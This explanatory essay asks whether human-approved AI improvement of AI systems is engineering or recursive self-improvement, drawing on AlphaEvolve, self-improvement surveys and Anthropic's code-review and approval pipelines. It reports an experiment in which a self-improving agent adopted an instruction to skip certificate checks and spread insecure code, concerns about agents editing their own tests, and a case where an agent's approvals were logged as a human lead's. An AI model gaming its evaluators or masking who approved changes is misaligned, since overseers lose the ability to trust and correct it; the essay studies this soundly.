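# Human approval of AI-proposed changes to AI systems: engineering or self-improvement?

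## How a loop with human approval works, and what is in dispute

AI systems now propose many of the changes that developers make to AI systems, including faster training code, new software for agents, and new experiments. Often a person must approve such a change before it takes effect. Some observers therefore describe the process as engineering with a very capable assistant, while others describe it as AI improving AI, with human approval at some point in the process. They can agree on every fact about a change and still disagree about how much the approval matters, so it helps to see where in the process it occurs.

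### One change, from goal to next model

Suppose a company is preparing to train a new language model. Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which is done by a kernel (a small, heavily used program that carries out one operation on an AI chip). An engineer sets the goal of making the kernel faster without changing its answers. The engineer also supplies the existing code and an automated evaluator, a program that scores or tests new versions without a person. This evaluator times each version on real chips and compares its output with the old version's.

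The company's current language model now writes a modified kernel. A specific change put forward by an AI system is called a proposal. This one is slower than the original, so the evaluator rejects it. The model receives the score and writes another version, repeating this for hundreds or thousands of attempts. The best version that passes becomes a pull request, a packaged code change submitted for review before it joins the shared codebase. An engineer reads it, tries a few matrix sizes that the tests left out to see whether it breaks, and accepts it. This step is an approval gate, meaning that the change has no effect until a person agrees to it. The company then merges the change into the shared codebase. If training runs start crashing the next morning, somebody will revert the change by undoing the merge. If all goes well, the company trains its next model with the faster kernel, and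 that model eventually takes over proposing changes.

This story is simplified, but Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) reported a similar real case in *AlphaEvolve*. Google DeepMind's coding agent sped up a kernel used to train Gemini, the model family that the agent itself runs on.

The loop has six stages: choosing the goal, proposing, testing, accepting, deploying and starting again. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides it into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation, with recursion as a further step. It treats acceptance as the last part of evaluation. That is fine for many purposes, but it obscures the point in dispute here, because a person can reject a change that tested well or accept one that tested badly.

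People can take part at any of the six stages. They can choose only the goal, work on proposals alongside the model, write the tests, or approve and reject changes. They can also let changes into the codebase freely and control only what the company releases. Somebody usually decides whether to run another round, with which model and how much computing power.

In a loop with human approval, much of the human work can happen outside the approval step. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) followed 123 rounds in which AI agents tried to extend a robot's library of skills. People made 113 repairs to the agent software, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a model that let it act (other authors call this scaffolding or a harness). That was about twice the number of changes the agent got into the library. Most of the repairs corrected the agents' instructions,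 memories or rewards. When the agent declined a task, the reasons it gave often pointed to a bug in the software around it, and several repairs began with such a diagnosis.

### What counts as self-improvement

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define self-improvement broadly in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the research literature. In their definition, a system takes part in improving itself or the things it produces, and some evaluator defines what counts as better. The definition still allows for a lot of human involvement. The evaluator matters just as much, because if the tests in the kernel example measured only speed, the new kernel would be faster but might be worse in some way that nobody measured.

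The word "itself" is hard to apply here because the model that wrote the faster kernel did not change; its successor got the benefit. Whether a successor belongs to the same "self" depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary, and people draw it differently. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, draws the boundary around a whole research operation, with its models, laboratories, computers and, where they take part, human researchers.

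The recursive version of the idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

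Good's argument concerns machines that design better machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets it as describing a feedback process in technological development, which can run through people, AI agents and automated evaluators together and need not consist of one program rewriting its own code. None of the argument's premises specifies who approves the designs, so requiring human approval at every step would be consistent with them. It is less clear whether an intelligence explosion would still follow, because that would depend on how quickly people approved designs and how often they refused.

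Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which each gain makes the system better able to make further gains. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in a separate survey, also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that repeated improvement is not enough. If the same model speeds up ten kernels in a row, the process becomes recursive only when the savings go into a model that is better at finding the next speedup.

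Some authors ask for more. Pu and colleagues distinguish three things that can change: the system's behaviour $h$, the rules $B$ by which it learns that behaviour, and the procedure $\mathcal{U}$ that revises those rules. In each round, with a prime marking the updated version,

$$h' = \mathcal{A}_B(h, E)$$

$$(B', \mathcal{U}') = \mathcal{U}(B, h', F)$$

In the top line, a learning process $\mathcal{A}$ that follows the current rules turns new experience $E$ into updated behaviour. In the bottom line, the revising procedure uses feedback $F$ to change both the rules and itself. They illustrate this with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent might change $h$ by adding an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests before submitting. It might change $B$ by revising the rule that selects its training examples, so that later versions learn more from missed tests.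 Or it might change how it revises such selection rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. Only this last change alters $\mathcal{U}$, and only a system that makes and reuses such changes meets their definition. A faster kernel falls well short of it, because it makes training cheaper but doesn't change the method of finding improvements.

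Although Pu and colleagues set the bar for recursion this high, they allow that human approval may remain part of the process. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. People who disagree about whether a process meets the definition may therefore be disagreeing about how deep the changes go or about whether humans take part.

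Researchers also use the term with much less evidence than it requires. For *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) read 114 studies in full. In 90 of them, the researchers described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. In 26, they claimed that the proposer, the part of the system that proposes changes, had itself improved. Showing this requires giving the earlier and later proposers the same starting system and budget, then comparing what each produces. Four of the 26 studies made this comparison. The others may well have produced better systems, but a proposer can improve a system without becoming better itself.

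### Three arrangements of people and tests

In their July 2026 survey, Chen, Wang and Qu sort methods by what they improve and by who validates the improvement. They distinguish three arrangements for validation.

Under per-change review, which the survey calls "human-in-the-loop", a person judges every proposal. AI-assisted coding is the standard example. For the kernel, an engineer would read each new version before it merges. Under outcome audit ("human-on-the-loop"), automated evaluators accept or reject the proposals, while people check the results or control release. The tests would accept or reject new kernel versions all week, and on Friday the engineer would check overall training speed before anything went into a real training run. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review, so the winning kernel would go straight into the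 training of the next model. *CARE* (2026), a paper on improving customer-service agents, uses the same three categories.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. In the kernel example, the evaluator rejected hundreds of versions that no person saw, and the engineer read one. This is per-change review if "each change" means each pull request, but outcome audit if it means each version the model wrote, because the tests did nearly all of the selecting. Both descriptions are accurate, so a company could choose whichever sounded better. Outcome audit is also a very broad category. It includes a team that spends a month examining every release and, on a literal reading of the definition, a researcher who glances at a final score.

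Chen, Wang and Qu find that nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed, dated 2024 to 2026, fall in the middle group, outcome audit. Closed loops are rare in every part of their map. They consider the safety stakes highest in closed loops that also modify their own evaluators, and so change the definition of "better".

The finding has several limitations. "Nearly all" is a description, not a count. The authors sorted papers by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts, with a single annotator making corrections, but abstracts often do not show who checked what. The sample favours recent papers from busy areas of research, and about one in seven of the 379 papers in a supplementary search were peripheral to the subject. The authors also warn that they can see practice inside the leading AI companies only through what those companies publish. It seems safe to conclude that most published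 research uses automated evaluators to choose among proposals and reserves human review for the results. It would be a mistake to infer the same of the companies, where code normally goes through pull requests and per-change review may be much more common.

In the middle group, which is common, evaluators choose and people audit, so much depends on the evaluators. In the survey's words, "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment." An approval gate hedges against that claim being wrong, and how well it does so depends on what the reviewer can see that the tests don't measure.

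### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about human approval tend to mix three questions: what to call the process, whether the human decision changes the result, and whether that decision keeps the process safe. Answering one does not settle the others.

Whether to call the process recursive self-improvement is partly a matter of definition. A loop that requires a human decision can qualify under the definition of Pu and colleagues, but not under Anthropic's, however fast it runs. No experiment will decide between the two definitions, though one can still ask which better describes what people care about.

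To find out whether human approval changes the result, one can compare what a team adopts with its reviewers in place and what it would have adopted on the tests alone. Reviewers who accept everything that passes the tests don't change what is adopted, but they can still slow improvement. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the amount of AI-written code has grown. Burtsev includes this effect in a mathematical model, as one of the factors that determine what fraction of the potential gain from better AI reaches the next system. That fraction can be high even with many people involved, if they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently, and it can be low in a highly autonomous process whose outputs keep failing their tests.

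Safety is a separate question, because a reviewer who is good at spotting slow or clumsy code may be bad at spotting dangerous code. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that could rewrite both an agent and its own procedure for improving that agent. The experimenters planted tasks with self-signed security certificates among those the system used to measure its progress. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean ones. A reviewer would have had to recognise one line of instructions as a security hole when it looked like a fix for failing tasks. A reviewer who missed it might still have changed the result considerably by rejecting a dozen other proposals, without making the process safe.

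There are three views on whether a loop with human approval is engineering or self-improvement. On the first, the process is engineering and the AI system is a tool as long as a person decides which changes take effect. On the second, the process is self-improvement whenever AI-made gains go into the systems that produce the next gains, whoever approves them. On the third, the answer depends on what the approver contributes. The approver's judgement may change which proposals are accepted, or the approver may only sign off on whatever passed the tests.

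## AlphaEvolve and the Gemini training kernel

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the coding agent that sped up a Gemini training kernel. By then, an algorithm the agent had produced had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year. Before a search starts, people choose which program to improve and how to score the results. The agent then works alone until the search ends. Much less is publicly known about what happens between the end of a search and the use of its result in production.

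### How the search works

The user supplies a working program and a scoring function. The program can be crude, with functions that only return a constant. The scoring function runs any version of the program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. Comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. In the example in Novikov and colleagues' white paper, the scoring function is outside those blocks, so AlphaEvolve can't raise its score by editing that function.

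In each round, the system builds a prompt from the current program, several earlier programs with their scores, and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers. A Gemini model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code to find and its replacement. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many ideas quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced fewer but better ones. The evaluator then runs the edited program, usually on easy tests first to reject bad versions early.

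AlphaEvolve stores promising programs in a database and draws on it for later prompts. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the agent to software for computing on encrypted data, a program must be correct and rank near the top to be stored. The database also keeps some variety, because a slower program may contain an idea that a later one can use.

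To see which parts of this design matter, Novikov and colleagues switched them off one at a time. Results got worse when they kept giving the model the same starting program, with no database of earlier attempts. Results also got worse when they used only a small language model, so a better Gemini should improve AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve can also have the model suggest additions to its own prompts and evolve those alongside the programs, and removing this feature made results worse too.

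The method works only where a program can do the scoring, which rules out tasks that need experiments by hand. The user typically has to write the scorer, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes, and the work involved varies a great deal. In their announcement, Novikov and colleagues reported setting up most of their mathematical experiments within hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. Both reports can be true, since a good scorer may take much longer to write than a first version.

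### The kernel

A chip can't multiply two very large matrices in one go, so the kernel cuts them into tiles and multiplies those. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and what else the kernel has to do. Google's engineers used to either search for good sizes afresh whenever the shapes changed, which interrupted research, or write a general rule by hand, which was slow and needed deep knowledge of the hardware. The team used AlphaEvolve to improve such a rule.

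The score was the kernel's running time on real TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The team automatically collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users. They used half of the shapes to guide the search and the other half to test whether the resulting rule worked on new shapes. The rule changes how the kernel divides up the work but not the mathematical operation, so Novikov and colleagues treat the kernel as correct by construction.

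The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The gap between those numbers shows how much of training the kernel accounts for. At 1.23 times the speed, an operation takes 1/1.23, or about 81.3%, of its former time, a cut of 18.7%. If the operation used to take up a share $s$ of training time, then

$$0.187\,s = 0.01, \qquad s \approx 0.053$$

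so the kernel accounted for about 5% of training. This is a rough figure because the 1% is rounded. If the true saving was anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, the share was between about 3% and 8%.

The kernel's share of training time also limits how much a faster version can save. Even an infinitely fast one would have saved only about 5%, so further large savings have to come from other parts of the process. If AlphaEvolve found ten successive savings of 1% each, training would take $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$ of the original time, a saving of about 9.6%. Halving the time would take 69 such savings. A 1% saving frees some computing power, which Google can use for a slightly longer training run or something else, but it doesn't make the next Gemini 1% better.

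The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Optimising such a kernel usually takes months of work according to the white paper, and weeks according to the announcement. Both say AlphaEvolve reduced this to days.

In 2025, Novikov and colleagues put the time for such gains to reach the next AlphaEvolve at "on the order of months" and called the gains so far moderate. They also suggested that the agent could help its successors in a second way, if the next Gemini models were trained to do unaided what the current ones can do only with AlphaEvolve's search. They presented this as a natural next step, not as something they had done.

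### Scheduling, chip design and attention

The data-centre result is the easiest to inspect, because the whole algorithm fits on one line. Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to Google's machines, has to avoid filling up a machine's memory while its processors still have room, since that spare capacity is then stranded. Let $c$ be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and $m$ the fraction of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule is

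$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so the rule prefers machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. For example, a job that would take 20% of each on one machine scores −2.4 there. If it would take 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory on another machine, it scores −4.75 there, and the first machine wins.

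The team scored candidates in a simulator built from past workloads, tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then rolled it out to all of Google's data centres. Later measurements confirmed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google uses that capacity for all of its work, not only AI.

The alternative to AlphaEvolve's rule was a neural network trained by trial and error, using deep reinforcement learning. Novikov and colleagues write that they preferred the rule because it performed better and because engineers could more easily interpret, debug, predict and deploy it. Since the more readable option also performed better, the case doesn't show whether they would have given up any performance for readability.

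AlphaEvolve worked on an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices, to reduce its area and power use. It found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers validated the change, and Google integrated it into an upcoming chip. But the software that later turns the circuit's description into a detailed circuit found the same improvement independently, so the chip would probably have had the saving anyway, and AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier.

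The fourth result concerns FlashAttention, the most common implementation of attention, the core calculation in the transformer models behind modern AI. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers don't normally touch. It sped up the attention kernel by 32% ("up to 32.5%" in the announcement) and the code around it by 15%. The code was for running a widely used model on GPUs, so the speedup would reduce the cost of running that model but not of training it.

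### Who did what

People chose all four targets. Alexander Novikov told the technology news site VentureBeat in May 2025 that the team tries "to identify critical pieces that can be accelerated" and will have the most impact. The white paper's account of the later steps varies more across the four.

| Result | Scorer | Check on correctness | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training kernel | Running time on TPUs; no author named | By construction; no human check described | In use; no approver named |
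| Scheduling | Data-centre simulator; no author named | Borg ranks only machines that can run the job; no human check described | In use across Google; no approver named |
| Chip circuit | One named engineer supplied the evaluation infrastructure | Four named people verified and validated the result | In an upcoming TPU; no approver named |
| FlashAttention | Running time; no author named | Automatic comparison on random inputs, then confirmation by human experts | No deployment reported |

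As the third column shows, the white paper describes human checks only for the circuit and the attention kernel, the two cases where a mistake could corrupt results. This is sensible, because a bad tiling rule makes a kernel slow and a bad scheduling rule wastes capacity, but neither should produce wrong answers. For FlashAttention, the experts established that the final code was correct for all possible inputs, which no number of random tests could have done.

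The record contains almost nothing about whether any of these changes required approval. For each application, the acknowledgements credit several senior people with "reviewing this work". The kernel's reviewers include Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind. It isn't clear whether they read the code, the results or a draft of the paper. The credits also list five authors who did most of the code reviews, but don't specify which code. Someone at Google very likely read the five-line scheduling rule before it went live across the company, but the white paper doesn't describe anyone doing so.

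Novikov and colleagues also don't report how many of AlphaEvolve's winning programs people rejected, or why. Without that number, nobody outside Google can tell whether review changed what the company adopted.

### Adoption since 2025

In an impact report of May 2026, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a core component of Google's infrastructure. Google's chip designers have used it regularly in designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small store of quickly accessible data. Similar work had taken people months. In Spanner, Google's database system, it cut by 20% the data the system writes to storage for each write a user requests. Its ideas for compilers reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9%.

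In the same report, Dean describes a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into next-generation TPUs. That doesn't sound much like the simple rewrite of 2025, but the report doesn't make clear whether it is a different circuit. The report also gives no new figure for Gemini's training time and doesn't describe human review of any of these changes.

Google has also moved on to agents that write TPU kernels more generally, including the one Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) present in *MaxKernel*. Voss (2026), in *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x*, reports that it achieved an average speedup of 2.32 times over human-written versions of eight production kernels. That figure isn't comparable with AlphaEvolve's 23%, because the kernels and starting points differ. Still, a speedup of that size on a kernel that takes up 5% of training time would save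 about 3% of the total. MaxKernel has a human-in-the-loop mode and an autonomous mode, so its users can decide whether a person takes part in the search.

By November 2026 Kavukcuoglu was describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is broader than AlphaEvolve. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same interview, adds that Google will not remove human oversight entirely. Neither statement specifies which decisions people will keep.

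### What one customer's engineers kept

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists four steps for using it: define the problem, measure, optimise and apply. The customer supplies the starting program and runs the evaluator on its own machines. In the last step, the customer deploys the optimised algorithm directly into production. The list has no separate review step. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after AlphaEvolve had explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, or more than 280 a day, which is too many for people to study one by one.

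JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, has described its side of the arrangement in more detail than Google has. Dmitrii Batkovich, one of its engineering directors, said, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." He was talking about JetBrains, so his remark is not evidence of how Google handles its own kernels.

JetBrains' *How We Use AlphaEvolve to Make Complex IDE Algorithms Faster* (2026) describes how those engineers made the decision. They wanted to speed up indexing, the background work that lets a code editor search a project and complete what a programmer types. They scored AlphaEvolve's candidates on an artificial benchmark and used ordinary software tests to catch errors. Most sessions of more than 50 rounds improved the benchmark score by 15–20%. The engineers then tried five candidates in the full product, and only two made a statistically significant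 difference. The best one cut indexing time from 17.4 to 16.6 seconds, or about 4.6%. Another had also done well on the benchmark but took 17.5 seconds, no better than the original code.

Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius summarise the result as an improvement of "over 15-20%" in the editor's performance, but that figure comes from a benchmark. JetBrains warns against celebrating such gains before testing the full product, and at the time of writing its engineers still planned to check whether users would notice any difference.

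## Who approves AI-written code at the AI companies

JetBrains' engineers had only five of AlphaEvolve's candidates to try in the full product. Anthropic (2026), by contrast, reports that as of September it was merging over 30,000 changes a day into its main codebase, and its model Claude writes most of the company's code. At five minutes each, one day's changes would take 2,500 hours to read, a full day's work for more than 300 reviewers. At least one team at Anthropic no longer asks a person to approve every change.

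### How much of the code and research is Claude's

Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. The May figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. It is probably too low, because the attribution misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes auto-generated files that no person typed. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but that figure also covered scripts and experimental code.

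In October 2026 Infobae reported, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The share may have risen by ten percentage points in four months or hardly changed, depending on what "contributions" includes. If it includes scripts and experiments, the comparable figure for the spring was already about 90%.

The amount of code has grown. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the third quarter, according to the filing, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The warning must apply to the later figure too.

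If an engineer writes 100 lines a day, as before, and Claude adds 900, Claude's share is 90%, but the engineer gets ten times as much done only if Claude's lines are worth as much as the engineer's. In an October 2025 post, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of low-value code. One reader objected that engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so for the guess to be right, merged code would have to have become much worse.

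The objection doesn't fully answer the point, because code can be well written and still not matter much. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that people wouldn't otherwise have done, so the fixes were useful but didn't save anyone four years. Still, Redwood's guess is older than the models now in use, and Anthropic's researchers put the gain higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median answer was about four times as much output as without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

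The number of merged changes also has problems as a measure of output. Anthropic compares an average of about 2,500 a day in May with "over 30,000" in September, a twelvefold rise. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart of daily merges, which shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th. The rise from May to early September is about sevenfold. The unit also changed between late May and mid-July, when Anthropic moved almost entirely from pull requests to "change requests" in its own review system. If the new system encourages people and agents to submit smaller changes, the count would rise without any more work getting done.

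None of these figures measures research. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is much closer to what people mean by AI improving AI. It is also less objective than a count of lines, because Anthropic's own models rated the work and the result depends on how they applied the word "led". "Under human supervision" could describe a researcher who approves every experiment or one who reads only the final write-up.

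In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers reviewed and accepted it. That share is now far out of date, but Pichai's description covered approval, whereas Anthropic's figures count only who wrote each line.

### The life of a change to Claude Code

The fullest account of approval covers changes to Claude Code itself. Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code, according to *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026). *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt) describes the steps a change goes through before it reaches users.

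Suppose Claude Code fails to open files with a space in their names, and an engineer asks Claude to fix this. Claude edits the code, then runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code). A second agent reads the edited lines without seeing the conversation that led to them. All of this happens before there is a pull request.

Once Claude opens one, three sets of checks apply:

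- The required tests run on each platform that Claude Code supports, and a failure blocks the merge. Programmers call this automated testing continuous integration, or CI.
- Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each suspected bug, and the system ranks those that survive by severity.
- A separate security review looks for vulnerabilities. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.

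InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight. The AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's commentary on the team's post.

Next, a classifier reads the change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. The fix for file names might well need no human approval, but changes to some parts of the codebase always need it, and paddo's list of these includes billing, the auto-updater and the CI files.

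These are sensible places to require human approval. Billing mistakes cost customers money. The auto-updater delivers new versions to users' machines, so a bad change could stop it from delivering the fix. The CI files control the tests that every other change has to pass, so an agent that could edit them freely could make its own work pass. Requiring approval for these files means that a person must approve changes to the automated evaluator, which is where Chen, Wang and Qu thought the safety stakes were highest.

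After approval, the change enters a merge queue, where the tests run again on the latest version of the codebase. This catches changes that work separately but break when combined. Once merged, the change is controlled by a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, followed by users on the "latest" channel and later those on the "stable" channel. The author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble and can turn off the flag or revert the change.

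The team uses two of the arrangements described earlier. Changes to billing get per-change review, and changes in the no-person tier get an outcome audit. Both kinds go through a pull request, so a pull request is no longer evidence that a person judged the change.

The one-person tier is harder to classify. The team says it wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, and that human can be the author. For a change that Claude wrote, the "author" may be the engineer who asked for it. That engineer has the advantage of knowing what the change is for, but may have read all of the code or none of it. Wang and the other two writers acknowledge this, and call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise stand-in for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

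### What the results show

InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) summarises the aim as reducing manual review time without increasing regressions or production incidents. To track human time, the team measures how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for human review. It uses revert and incident rates as a guardrail, since a rise would mean that people are spending the time they saved on repairs.

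From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. It doesn't follow that the team had fewer failures to deal with. Taking the two figures at their minimum, the number of reverted changes went up:

$$2 \times (1 - 0.4) = 1.2$$

That is 20% more reverts than before. The true number could be higher or lower, because both figures are given only as "more than". For example, if merges rose to 2.1 times their earlier number and the reverted share fell by 55%, there would have been about 5% fewer reverts.

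The falling share is good news for the process and counts against the worry that quality would collapse once people stopped reading everything. But it is weak evidence about what human approval contributes. Anthropic released several stronger models during those months, including Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 at the start of September, so the code may have had fewer errors to catch. A larger number of small, safe changes would also lower the share. Isolating the effect of human approval would require randomly assigning similar changes to the no-person and one-person tiers and comparing how often each group failed.

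Reverts also reflect only problems that someone noticed and traced to a change. A change that makes Claude Code slightly worse at a rare task, or weakens a rarely needed safeguard, may stay in the codebase for years.

paddo's objection is that every reviewer in the process is Claude. Five agents voting on a suspected bug don't give five independent opinions if they share a blind spot. paddo has models from other companies review code after Claude has done so, and checked the logs for about five weeks in September and October. In 51 cases a second model had reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them it found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and in 29 it found a serious one. One was a refund counted twice after a payment timed out.

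As paddo admits, these numbers are rough. Some code changed between the two reviews, one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases, and Claude was running at medium effort. A second review by Claude might also have found some of the bugs, but the logs include no such comparison. Still, Anthropic's retrospective analysis of its own automated reviewer suggests a similar limit. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. That is a substantial gain, since good engineers had missed these bugs, but Claude would have missed the other two thirds as well.

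Code review also keeps a team familiar with its own code. InfoQ reports that, according to the Claude Code team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of the tool's codebase. That was probably true of many large programs before AI, but it matters more when people approve only the riskiest changes, because judging those often requires knowledge of distant parts of the program.

### From review comments to approvals

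In March 2026 Anthropic launched Code Review, a team of agents that comments on pull requests, modelled on the system it used internally. The launch post, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, says the agents won't approve pull requests, which is "still a human call". Anthropic presented the product as help for overstretched reviewers. The share of its own pull requests that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong.

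One of those findings concerned a one-line change to a production service. It looked like a routine change, which people normally approve quickly, but it would have broken the service's login system. The engineer fixed it before merging and said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it alone. Claude found the problem, but a person still made the decision. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, training material that was online in August, describes the same arrangement. Claude's findings don't approve or block a change by themselves, and a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code, still has to approve it.

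By autumn this division was no longer standard. GitHub let its Copilot agent approve pull requests in September, and Anthropic followed on 23 November with Claude Ship, as KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026) reports. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a suite of agents that review, fix and approve changes under a policy. One agent looks for bugs, and another repairs failed tests and responds to comments. The third, Claude Approvals, works out whose approval a change still needs and can give its own where the policy allows. Claude may also have written the change, so one model can now do every step between the request and the merge.

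People still write the policy. It is a file in the repository that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the code, and where Claude may approve. Billing code might need two people and test data only one. The rules can also depend on the size of a change or on a model's judgement of its risk. The company's documentation, Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, includes a frank list of ways in which a change can merge although nobody but its author has looked at it:

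- If the policy asks for one person, the author can be that person.
- If it asks for none, a change written by a bot can merge when no person has seen it.
- If a GitHub rule requires one approval, Claude's can count as that approval.
- If a rule lets Claude approve without first requiring a code review, Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

The third item differs from the Claude Code team's own rule that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Claude Approvals counts people's approvals separately, but a GitHub rule that simply requires one approval doesn't. A company that set up such a rule years ago, when only people could satisfy it, could therefore believe it still requires human approval.

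With these tools, much of the human decision moves from individual changes to the policy, so the most important approval is the one for changes to the policy file. Anthropic has taken some precautions there. Claude Approvals reads the version of the policy already on the main branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it. According to Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026), the command for submitting changes through Claude Ship won't commit edits to files that set rules, including those in the policy folder, so a developer has to commit them by hand. But anyone with permission to merge a policy file can turn Claude Approvals on.

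Even a strict policy depends on knowing who approved what. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a paper by Adam Manji, technical lead at the financial startup Bashi AI, describes a case where nobody could tell. During a period when merges needed a second person's approval, a coding agent submitted all 86 approvals that Manji's account gave to engineers' pull requests. Of the 263 merges subject to this rule, 71 (27%) had no other approval. GitHub recorded each of the agent's approvals as Manji's own decision, so an auditor would have seen a person's name on every one. Manji had kept no record of which approvals he had decided himself and which he had delegated, so even he couldn't tell them apart afterwards.

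### Approving an action and approving a change

Coding agents also request approval for actions they take while working, which is easy to confuse with approval of the code they write. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can edit and which networks it can reach. It needs approval to do anything outside those limits, such as downloading a package. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of a person.

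The second agent sees the request, a compact transcript and the relevant tool results, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It checks for dangers such as leaking passwords or destroying data. If it refuses, the first agent must find a materially safer method or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty requests in one turn, Codex stops the turn.

This protects the computer and its data while the agent works, but it doesn't determine whether the resulting code is good or should join the codebase. A company can automate all of these action approvals and still have a person judge every merge. It could also have a person confirm each command but let finished changes merge automatically if they pass the tests. That would be tedious and would give people little control over what the company adopts.

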